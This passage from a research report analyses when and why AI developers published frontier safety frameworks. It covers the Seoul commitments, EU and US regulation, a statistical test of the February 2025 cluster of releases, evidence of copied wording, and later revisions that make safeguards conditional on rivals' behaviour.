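| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 | Signed seven months later | Start-up working on coding models |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Already signed | Close behind |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Already signed | Far behind |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Already signed | Behind with its own models, but sold OpenAI's |
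| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 | Already signed | Behind |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 | Already signed | Close behind |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | Already signed | Behind |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 | Already signed | Behind with its own models, but sold chips to the leaders |

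The three leading developers published their safety frameworks over eight months. Two much smaller developers followed in the summer of 2024, and then nobody published one for seven months. Seven more developers published frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025, almost all of them within about a week. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, which is consistent with this rise from five to twelve.

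Naver and Magic wrote frameworks without having leading models. Magic's policy promised detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before the company deployed frontier coding models, and used a score of 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench as a trigger. Naver planned to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Lacking a leading model may even have made it easier to write a framework, because a company far below its own thresholds may never have to pay for the safeguards it has promised. Its framework is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to bear those costs than the same document from OpenAI would be.

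The dates are approximate. Nvidia's framework is dated 17 February 2025, but a 14 March copy of METR's list of published policies still had Nvidia among the companies without one. METR may have been slow to update the list, or Nvidia may have put the framework online weeks after finishing it. Gaps of a day or two between other companies in February are little evidence that one copied another, since a framework takes longer than that to write.

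### Announced intentions, drafts and final policies

The order of adoption depends on whether beta and draft versions count. OpenAI published its framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. xAI published two drafts in February 2025 and a final policy on 20 August. If only final policies count, OpenAI falls from second to eleventh, xAI falls from tenth to last, and Google DeepMind becomes second.

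December 2023 is the better adoption date for OpenAI, despite the framework's "beta" label, because OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, under the beta. xAI's draft covered only future models that weren't yet in development, so it placed no duties on Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. For that reason, August 2025 is the better date for xAI.

Ordering developers by when they announced a framework, rather than when they published it, changes the order again. OpenAI announced in October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its framework, that it was writing a policy on catastrophic risks. Seven of the twelve developers announced their intention on the same day, by signing the Seoul commitments. Two of the seven, Naver and Meta, then published their frameworks seven and a half months apart. A rival can respond to an announcement as well as to a finished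 document, so a study of who influenced whom needs both dates.

A stricter definition of adoption would depend on what the frameworks contain. In METR's comparison, only the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lack capability thresholds. Cohere's deals largely with present-day problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes a model that only equals the best of them. The Seoul commitments' definition includes models that match the most advanced ones. Meta's framework also covered such models at first, but Zhu found that Meta dropped the words "match or" in March 2025 without changing the version number.

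Nine developers count as adopters if a framework must include capability thresholds. This definition excludes Naver, one of the two early small adopters, so it affects any argument about whether frameworks spread beyond the leading companies.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published the text on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen initial signatories included ten companies in the table, all but Magic and Nvidia. The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

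Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The text also sets out how companies should manage those risks:

- They assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they chose them.
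- They describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one.
- In the extreme case, they don't develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.

Signatories also promised to assign internal responsibility and resources for meeting these commitments, to be open about how they were carrying them out, and to explain what role outsiders such as governments play. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

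These promises leave the most important choices to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and the text contains no penalty for missing the deadline. But it does specify what a framework should contain, so two companies that followed it faithfully would have published similar documents even if neither had read the other's.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had added four more companies to its list: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic had adopted its policy seven months earlier.

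Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit, if xAI's draft counts, six of them in the last nine days of that period. Nvidia followed within a week, judging by the date on its document.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic published frameworks before signing the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had no earlier framework to copy. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul announcement, when Google must already have been discussing the commitments. So at most two developers, OpenAI and Magic, could have followed a rival's framework before they had made, or were about to make, the same promise to governments. The eight developers that published after signing may still have copied their rivals' frameworks, but their commitments had already given them a separate reason to publish.

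### Signatories that haven't published

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a framework, an adoption rate of 60%. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks. The adoption rate would be 70% if both were counted, or 45% if frameworks had to include capability thresholds.

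Nine of the eleven US signatories have published safety frameworks, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere (Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by December 2025.

Some of the eight could argue that they haven't broken their promise, because the commitments cover only frontier models and several of the eight have never built one. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before the summit. But companies in a similar position, such as Naver and Cohere, published frameworks anyway, and the promise to publish has no exception for companies behind the frontier. METR has written an example framework for such developers.

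The excuse is weakest for Mistral and Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades among nine leading AI companies. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, when the institute finished collecting evidence. Lack of concern doesn't fully explain Z.ai's missing framework, because its chief executive signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute also credits Z.ai, despite having no framework, with some meaningful preparations for incidents and for risks from using its own models internally.

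The number of adopters has barely changed since February 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* gave "at least 12" in November, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve in December. Zhu's collection, which runs to the end of July 2026, also has twelve, and no later adopter is known. METR's current index can't be used to confirm the latest total because it shows only versions of Anthropic's framework.

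This plateau matters because the companies still without a framework had more examples to follow than any earlier adopter, as well as METR's drafts and offer of help. If examples alone were enough, some of these companies should have published by now. But they may be the ones that care least about what Anthropic and OpenAI do, and the deadline that prompted the others had already passed.

### Developers that never signed

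The 60% rate covers only developers that signed the Seoul commitments. Of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, five had published a framework, or 56%. Two of the others, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Adding them to the 20 signatories lowers the rate from 60% to 55% (12 of 22).

Counting other developers could lower the adoption rate much further. Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent and Apple all train their own large models and haven't signed either. There is no obvious place to stop counting, because thousands of companies train models of some kind and a safety framework for severe risks makes sense for only a few of them. A fair rate would use a fixed list of developers above some level of capability, drawn up before checking which ones had adopted a framework. Nobody seems to have made such a list in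 2023, when it would have been most useful.

All twelve companies that adopted safety frameworks are now signatories, and none of the best-known non-signatories has published a framework. This doesn't show that signing leads companies to publish, because companies that already meant to publish had little to lose by signing, and four of the twelve published before they signed.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for safety problems, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments, but they don't require each company to publish a framework with its own thresholds for severe risk. DeepSeek could therefore keep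 all of these promises and still count as a non-adopter in the table.

The Chinese commitments don't add to the number of developers that have published a safety framework. But they came seven months after the Seoul commitments and cover similar ground, so the Chinese companies, or the alliance that brought them together, may have borrowed the general idea. Since the companies signed one text together, their signatures can't show which of them influenced the others.

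Chinese developers also have less need to show their good intentions through voluntary documents, because Chinese regulators already impose binding rules on AI services. The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for safety frameworks largely to this regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework is a risk management framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that develops its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI. METR and Zhu don't include it, perhaps because it offers guidance to developers in general. Including it would bring the count to thirteen.

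### When publishing stopped being voluntary

A developer that publishes a safety framework because a law requires it isn't copying its peers. Three sets of rules now matter, and they began at different times and cover different companies.

| Rules | When they apply | Which developers have a framework duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | New models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Keep a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, if they follow the Code |
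| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same large developers as in California | Publish a framework and follow it |

The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must send their frameworks to the AI Office, as a speaker also says in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. They generally don't have to publish the frameworks in full. Mistral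 signed the Code, so it may have a framework that only officials have read.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had taken no public position.

California's law, signed on 29 September 2025, is the first of the three to require publication outright. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that covered developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. A company's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so Google DeepMind can't avoid the requirements by being a small part of a large group. Magic almost certainly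 falls below the revenue threshold. Whether the law covers companies such as Naver and G42 depends on how much computing power they have used for training, which they may not disclose.

New York's law borrows heavily from California's, including its definition of a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the legal news site Mondaq. Since California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, New York's law will probably not lead many developers to publish one for the first time.

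All twelve developers published their first versions before any of these duties began. xAI's first version was a draft, however, and its final policy appeared on 20 August 2025, eighteen days after the European rules took effect, so the final policy can't count as a purely voluntary decision. If the draft doesn't count as adoption, only eleven developers adopted frameworks voluntarily.

The companies that adopted frameworks in February 2025 could already see laws coming. The EU AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first two drafts of the Code to November and December of that year. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, although the governor vetoed it. A company that expected to need a framework within a year or two had little reason not to publish one in time for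 the summit. These adoptions were voluntary in that no law yet required them, but the expected downside of holding back was already growing.

Some later documents were plainly written to comply with the law. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. On 30 December, xAI followed with a retitled Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the one used in SB 53. Someone who didn't know about the law could easily mistake xAI's release, eleven days after Anthropic's, for a quick response to a rival. Microsoft's February 2026 revision changed its review from every six months to every twelve, citing regulatory obligations.

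From 2026 onwards, a large developer's first framework is weak evidence about copying. One from a small start-up below the legal thresholds would be more informative, because the start-up could still choose whether to write it. Mistral is an intermediate case. If it has already written a framework for the AI Office, publishing it would be voluntary but would take little extra effort.

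## Does the order of adoption show copying or a common cause?

The early frameworks are the best place to look for copying because no law required them. In February 2026, Anthropic said one success of its own framework was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI's came three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after.

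Neither company mentioned Anthropic when it announced its framework. OpenAI (2023) described its plans that October in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, presenting the framework as an extension of its own work. It already ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. The board had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, and it had reviewed GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so OpenAI had a rule of this kind before Anthropic published its policy.

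But OpenAI also wrote that the board had features "often discussed in the context of responsible scaling policies". It said it wasn't using that name for its framework because models can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale. So OpenAI's staff knew about the idea and wanted to set their version apart from it. That is some evidence that the idea influenced the framework's design, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI wouldn't have written a framework without it. When the framework came out in December, OpenAI's head of preparedness gave a different reason for it in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science."

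Google DeepMind's account is less direct. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework built on the company's own research and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". The UK government had promoted that term since October 2023, when it wrote in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that several companies were already putting the approach into action. If officials took the idea from Anthropic, Anthropic could have influenced Google DeepMind through the government, without anyone at Google DeepMind deciding to follow a rival.

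These accounts are all somewhat self-serving. Anthropic justifies its policy partly by its influence on others, and companies don't like to credit a competitor. GovAI supports Anthropic's account, writing in its analysis that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, but it doesn't give examples.

### Why the dates don't settle it

The economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem in 1993. Suppose each developer's safety effort is $y = r + \beta \bar{y}$, where $r$ is the effort it would make for its own reasons, $\bar{y}$ is the average effort of the group, and $\beta$ is the strength of copying. If all developers have the same $r$, they settle at

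$$\bar{y} = \frac{r}{1 - \beta}$$

Everyone's effort is 10 both when $r = 10$ with no copying and when $r = 5$ with copying at $\beta = 0.5$. An outside event doesn't help us tell these cases apart unless we know how strongly it directly affects each developer. If effort rises by 4 after a summit, the summit might have raised $r$ by 4 with no copying, or it might have raised $r$ by 2 and copying doubled the effect.

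OpenAI's framework can't have caused Anthropic's, which was published first, but the order of publication doesn't show that later developers copied earlier ones, because developers can respond to the same cause at different speeds. If three companies had received identical advice in September 2023, and one had nearly finished its framework while the others needed three and eight months to write theirs and get legal approval, the publication dates would have been the same. To measure copying, we need something that changes one developer's reasons for adopting a framework without changing the others', as the narrow shareholder votes did in other industries.

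### Causes that developers shared

Of several possible common causes, shared advice is the most obvious for the first two frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR (then called ARC Evals) helped Anthropic write its policy and, a few days after the policy came out, published an outline of what such a policy should contain. OpenAI's framework is structured similarly to that outline. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, so ARC Evals had worked with both companies before either had a framework.

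Developers also talked to each other directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and OpenAI's update describes a working group there on confidentially telling other developers about dangerous capabilities. The forum later published guidance on what frameworks should contain. Staff also carried ideas between companies. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the two companies' leaders may have shared views on catastrophic risk long before 2023.

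New models gave all developers new reasons to worry. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could sometimes cut hours off research relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to METR, OpenAI judged in late 2024 that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Such findings might explain why the leading developers wrote frameworks, but they explain Cohere's framework less well because it mostly covers present-day problems.

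In September 2023, the UK government also asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including responsible capability scaling. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) lists seven that replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The request can't have been enough on its own to make companies publish frameworks, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft didn't do so until February 2025 and Inflection never did.

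By then, developers were also expecting regulation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), written shortly before the Paris summit, notes that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice already included a commitment to adopt a framework and make it available to the AI Office. The last shared cause, the deadline set at Seoul, is the easiest to test because it fell on a known date.

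### How unlikely is the February cluster?

Six developers (G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia) published their first frameworks between 4 and 17 February 2025, a two-week window centred on the Paris summit. Meta published its first on 3 February, a day before the window began.

Anthropic's publication starts the clock, so it doesn't count in the test. There are 517 days from 20 September 2023 to the end of the window. If each of the other eleven developers had been equally likely to publish on any of those days, the chance that a particular one would publish in the window is $p = 14/517$, or about 2.7%. We would expect 0.3 of the eleven to do so. The chance of six or more is

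$$P(X \geq 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in six million.

This calculation is misleading if frameworks were becoming more common over time anyway. Starting the count at the Seoul announcement on 21 May 2024 partly corrects for this. Another version counts Nvidia and xAI as outside the window because their adoption dates are doubtful. The cluster still does not look like chance with either change.

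| Version of the test | Developers | Expected in window | Actual | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's publication | 11 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 in 6 million |
| From the Seoul announcement | 9 | 0.46 | 6 | 1 in 750,000 |
| From Anthropic's publication, with Nvidia and xAI outside the window | 11 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 in 6,600 |

The binomial formula assumes that developers choose their dates independently, and both copying and a deadline would violate that assumption. These tiny probabilities therefore don't distinguish between the two. If one release had prompted five others, we would also see a cluster, whenever the first one came out.

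The evidence for a deadline is that the cluster coincided with the summit. If the six releases are treated as a single event that could have started on any day, the chance that it would start in the window is 2.7%, or 5% counting from the Seoul announcement. That is still decent evidence, but much weaker than a chance of one in six million would be.

Other evidence makes it almost certain that the deadline affected when developers published. G42 (2025) began its announcement by saying that it had signed the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind (2025) dated the second version of its framework 4 February, but it had published the first nine months earlier, so copying peers' first adoption cannot explain the timing of the second.

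The companies may still have been copying one another. A company might have signed at Seoul because its competitors were signing, and then published because it had signed, which would produce the same February dates. The earlier frameworks may also have shaped the promise, since Pistillo notes that the frameworks promised at Seoul would contain the core elements of the existing ones. Some companies may also have waited to see whether others would meet the deadline before deciding how seriously to take it.

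We can still compare how often companies published frameworks before and after they promised to. Nineteen companies other than Anthropic eventually signed the Seoul commitments. In the eight months between Anthropic's publication and the Seoul announcement, these companies had Anthropic's example but had made no such promise, and two of them (11%) published a framework. One of the two, Google DeepMind, did so four days before the announcement. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss its framework at the summit, so Seoul may have influenced even that case. Thirteen of the companies that signed in May 2024 had no framework yet, and seven of those (54%) published one in the nearly nine months up to the end of the Paris summit.

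The companies that signed were probably more willing than the rest, and by 2025 their models were more capable, so the promise doesn't explain the whole difference between the two groups. But without the promise, few developers followed Anthropic's example, even with METR's outline and the UK's request.

### Developers with little at stake in the race

Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic all published safety commitments, though none of them stood to gain or lose much if Anthropic trained its next model a few months sooner or later. They are the closest examples in the record of developers whose payoffs don't depend on their peers. If competition at the frontier were the only reason to copy, we would not expect developers so far from it to do so.

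For each, there were also similar companies that had the same examples to follow but didn't publish. Three of the four pairs below signed the Seoul commitments on the same day.

| Published | Similar company that didn't | What they have in common | What might explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Samsung Electronics | Large South Korean technology companies | Samsung's own framework covers AI on its devices |
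| G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi organisations that train models | G42 relies on US partners and had expert help |
| Cohere | Mistral AI | Start-ups outside the US that sell models to businesses | Mistral releases many models' weights, though so did Meta |
| Magic | Poolside | Start-ups that train coding models | Magic later signed the Seoul commitments and Poolside didn't |

Seeing rivals publish can't have been enough, because only one company in each pair published. G42 may well have published a safety policy to help persuade American officials and suppliers that it was a safe customer. It needs advanced American chips, which it can't import without US export licences. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, and G42's announcement names Microsoft and Nvidia among its partners.

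The other three also had outsiders to impress. Naver's home government had co-hosted the Seoul summit less than a month before Naver published its framework. Cohere sells to large businesses, whose purchasing departments compare suppliers' policies. Magic announced a $320 million funding round about eight weeks after its framework came out, so it was probably talking to investors while writing it.

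Some of these incentives do not depend on peers. If American officials wanted a framework from G42 whether or not other companies had one, G42 was acting in its own interest, not copying. Peers matter when outsiders compare companies, for instance if an investor who has read OpenAI's framework asks Magic why it has none. A company far from the frontier is not motivated by the race for the best model, but it still has a reason to compare well with its peers.

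Magic is still the most interesting of the four because it had made no promise to a government. But a start-up that hopes to build very capable AI might have written such a policy because its founders took the risks seriously, and one company isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

A broader comparison doesn't settle the matter either. All five signatories that were at or close behind the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published frameworks, compared with seven of the other fifteen. If position had no effect on publishing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. But Mistral and Z.ai arguably belong in the first group, and moving them there changes the counts to five of seven and seven of thirteen, which are hardly different.

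### What shared wording can prove

A developer that copied a rival's framework might leave traces in the text. METR found that the dangers frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Developers could have chosen these independently because they are the dangers that worry experts most, so similarities that the subject matter doesn't require are better evidence of copying.

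The best example of apparent copying is Naver's framework. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Naver's framework, published 31 days later, uses the same two figures but applies the sixfold trigger to performance instead of compute. Anthropic's first policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI's beta a twofold one, so six is an unusual figure for two developers to share. It is also unclear what a sixfold increase in performance would mean, though the figure makes sense for computing power. Naver's staff most likely borrowed the figure and changed what it measured, perhaps in translation.

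Microsoft's framework also shares language with OpenAI's. Its highest threshold for weapons concerns help in developing "a highly dangerous novel threat", a phrase OpenAI had used in the beta version of its framework. Both companies also rate risks as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may have helped develop these ideas from the start, since the two companies ran a joint safety board. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is a small variation on Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

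Another approach is to look for features that were in the leaders' frameworks but were not in the Seoul commitments. One is a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, so that the results don't understate the danger. METR found this in all three leaders' frameworks and in four of the other nine (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon). These four must have got the idea from somewhere other than the Seoul commitments, though not necessarily from a rival.

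Developers had several templates to borrow from. Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers describe the safeguards they plan to apply at each threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft for developers behind the frontier, with preliminary tests that need few resources and a general capability threshold. Magic's policy has much the same design, with a coding benchmark as the trigger for more serious work, though METR could equally have learned from Magic. G42 credits METR and SaferAI, another organisation that assesses AI risk management, with helping to shape its framework. More recently, METR (2025) released example wording into the public domain, so anyone can paste it into a policy.

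Templates make shared wording much weaker evidence of copying. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have copied a rival's document or not, and a copier would include some distinctive provision 80% of the time. If only 10% of non-copiers would think of the provision independently, finding it raises the probability of copying from 50% to 89%. If a popular template contains the provision, perhaps 60% of non-copiers would include it, and the probability rises to only 57%. Naver's sixfold figure is useful evidence because it doesn't look like something from a template, though an unpublished draft could have contained it.

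Even clear borrowing shows only how a company wrote its framework. A company that had to publish by February for its own reasons would still save time by reading its rivals' frameworks. Naver had already signed the Seoul commitments when it used Google DeepMind's figure, so the borrowing is weak evidence of why it published.

The frameworks also differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

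Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the best of twelve scores will always be above the median. But developers passed up some measures that took little effort and were easy to see. Anthropic's policy has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. Only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention anything similar, and the other eight frameworks scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. Naming such a person wouldn't delay a release, so if developers strongly wanted to match Anthropic, more of them should have done it.

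The late adopters don't seem to have conformed either. Late-adopting hospitals tended to take the standard version of quality management, but Cohere and Nvidia, the last two developers to publish, departed furthest from the leaders' model. Cohere's focus on present-day problems probably suits its business customers, so it could be a sensible adaptation, but it could also be a way to meet the deadline without promising much.

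### How the theories fare

The idea that developers adopted frameworks out of self-interest, because their payoffs depended on what peers did, fits OpenAI well. It competed directly with Anthropic and announced a framework within weeks of Anthropic's. The idea fits Anthropic less well, since in the earlier two-developer example Anthropic would have lost by adopting alone. But Anthropic hoped others would follow, and that hope could have made adopting first worthwhile. Rivalry among frontier developers doesn't explain why Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic adopted frameworks, but customers and investors comparing them with other developers might.

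Conformity explains the pattern of adoption less well. If every developer wanted to match the whole group about equally, the hold-outs would have felt the most pressure after February 2025, yet adoption stopped then. But each developer may want to match only a few peers it chooses. Z.ai and MiniMax may care more about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, than about Anthropic.

Social learning is consistent with the borrowed wording, because a developer that doesn't know how often to test its models has good reason to copy a better-informed company. The timing fits less well. In a cascade, later developers should adopt as soon as they face the choice, but nobody published for seven months after Magic, even though five examples already existed. The companies with a deadline may have seen no reason to hurry.

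If developers are motivated by altruism towards the public, they should do less as their rivals do more. The contents of the later frameworks are consistent with this, although the growing number of frameworks seems to contradict it. Cohere and Nvidia promised less than the leaders, as altruists would if they thought others were already dealing with the problem. But companies would also promise less if they didn't want the expense, or if their models weren't dangerous enough to need more.

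The remaining theories can't be tested with this record. Reciprocity depends on whether a developer thought its rival had done it a favour, and inequality aversion depends on what each company's framework cost, which none of them publishes. Concern for esteem predicts more copying of visible measures than of hidden ones, but outsiders can compare only the visible ones. Norm following mainly predicts how developers react when someone breaks a norm, so a list of first adoptions can't test it.

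Any theory of unprompted copying has to rely on OpenAI and Magic, the only two followers whose frameworks weren't prompted by a promise to governments. Both cases have other plausible explanations, so more statistics wouldn't fix the comparison.

### What would settle it

Internal documents could show whether Anthropic's policy prompted OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI's staff were already drafting the framework before 19 September 2023, Anthropic's publication can't have prompted the decision, although they might have heard about Anthropic's plans from METR. If they began in the following week and circulated Anthropic's policy with comments, Anthropic's claim would look much stronger.

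Interviews would also help if researchers included companies like Mistral that never published a framework. People who adopted a measure can find a reason for it afterwards, but people who read the same frameworks and decided not to act could say what would have changed their decision.

Adoption dates would be much better evidence of copying if some developers had learned of a rival's plans before others. Suppose a developer told members of the Frontier Model Forum about a new safeguard in confidence, three months before announcing it. If members adopted the safeguard before the announcement and similar non-members adopted it only afterward, then learning of the rival's choice probably led members to adopt it earlier, since a new law or an alarming model would have reached both groups at once. The comparison would not isolate copying if the forum had also advised its members to adopt the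 safeguard.

Researchers could also study individual provisions instead of whole frameworks. Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria give 780 observations, and each revision adds more. The observations aren't independent, but they would show whether a provision found in no law or template tends to spread from the developer that introduced it, and which developers adopt it.

Any of this could show that developers influence each other, but to find out why, researchers would also need cases where a developer ran its own tests of a safeguard after a rival had adopted it and found that it didn't work. A developer that had been learning from its rival should then drop the safeguard, while a conformist would tend to keep it. A developer worried about customers would also keep it, unless customers couldn't see it.

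## How do developers respond when one rival retreats or moves first?

Developers have revised their published safety frameworks many times since 2023, and rivals can read every new version. These revisions are another place to look for copying. Some developers have also written down what they would do if a rival did less on safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones, according to Zhu's summary. Google DeepMind added a related provision five months later, in version 3.0 of its framework. When deciding whether to deploy a model, it can now consider how much risk the model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

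Anthropic has had a clause of this kind since its first policy. GovAI notes that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. METR had recommended such flexibility in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have taken the idea from METR rather than Anthropic.

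In the February 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic explicitly made delaying development conditional on its lead over competitors. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Each of these clauses gives a strategic reason for doing less. A safeguard prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, and a delay hurts a developer more if a rival uses it to take the lead. A pure conformist would also do less when its rivals did, but it would have no reason to ask who was ahead or how much risk its own model added. The clauses are therefore evidence against pure conformity for the measures they cover, which are mostly burdensome safeguards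 and delays. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company can give a respectable reason for something it would do anyway. It also doesn't apply to measures that take little effort, such as publishing a report.

GovAI points out that Anthropic previously started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the 2026 version of its policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

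Under strategic interdependence, the starting point can decide the outcome. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that adopts a measure gains 1 if its rival also adopts it and loses 4 if the rival doesn't. If both start with the measure and drop it only if the other does, both will keep it and gain 1. If both start without it and adopt it only if the other does, neither will ever adopt it and both will get 0. The payoffs and each developer's best response to the other are the same in both cases.

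Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and it could match them at a similar cost. This promise doesn't depend on a strategic motive. It is closer to social learning than to conformity, because it requires evidence that the safeguards work, beyond the fact that a competitor has them.

### Anthropic's reasons for retreating

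The biggest change in the 2026 version was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also turned a planned standard for security against state-backed theft into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards. By Zhu's count, 60 existing commitments changed in substance, and 56 of them became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Anthropic also added 26 commitments, including a requirement to report publicly every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

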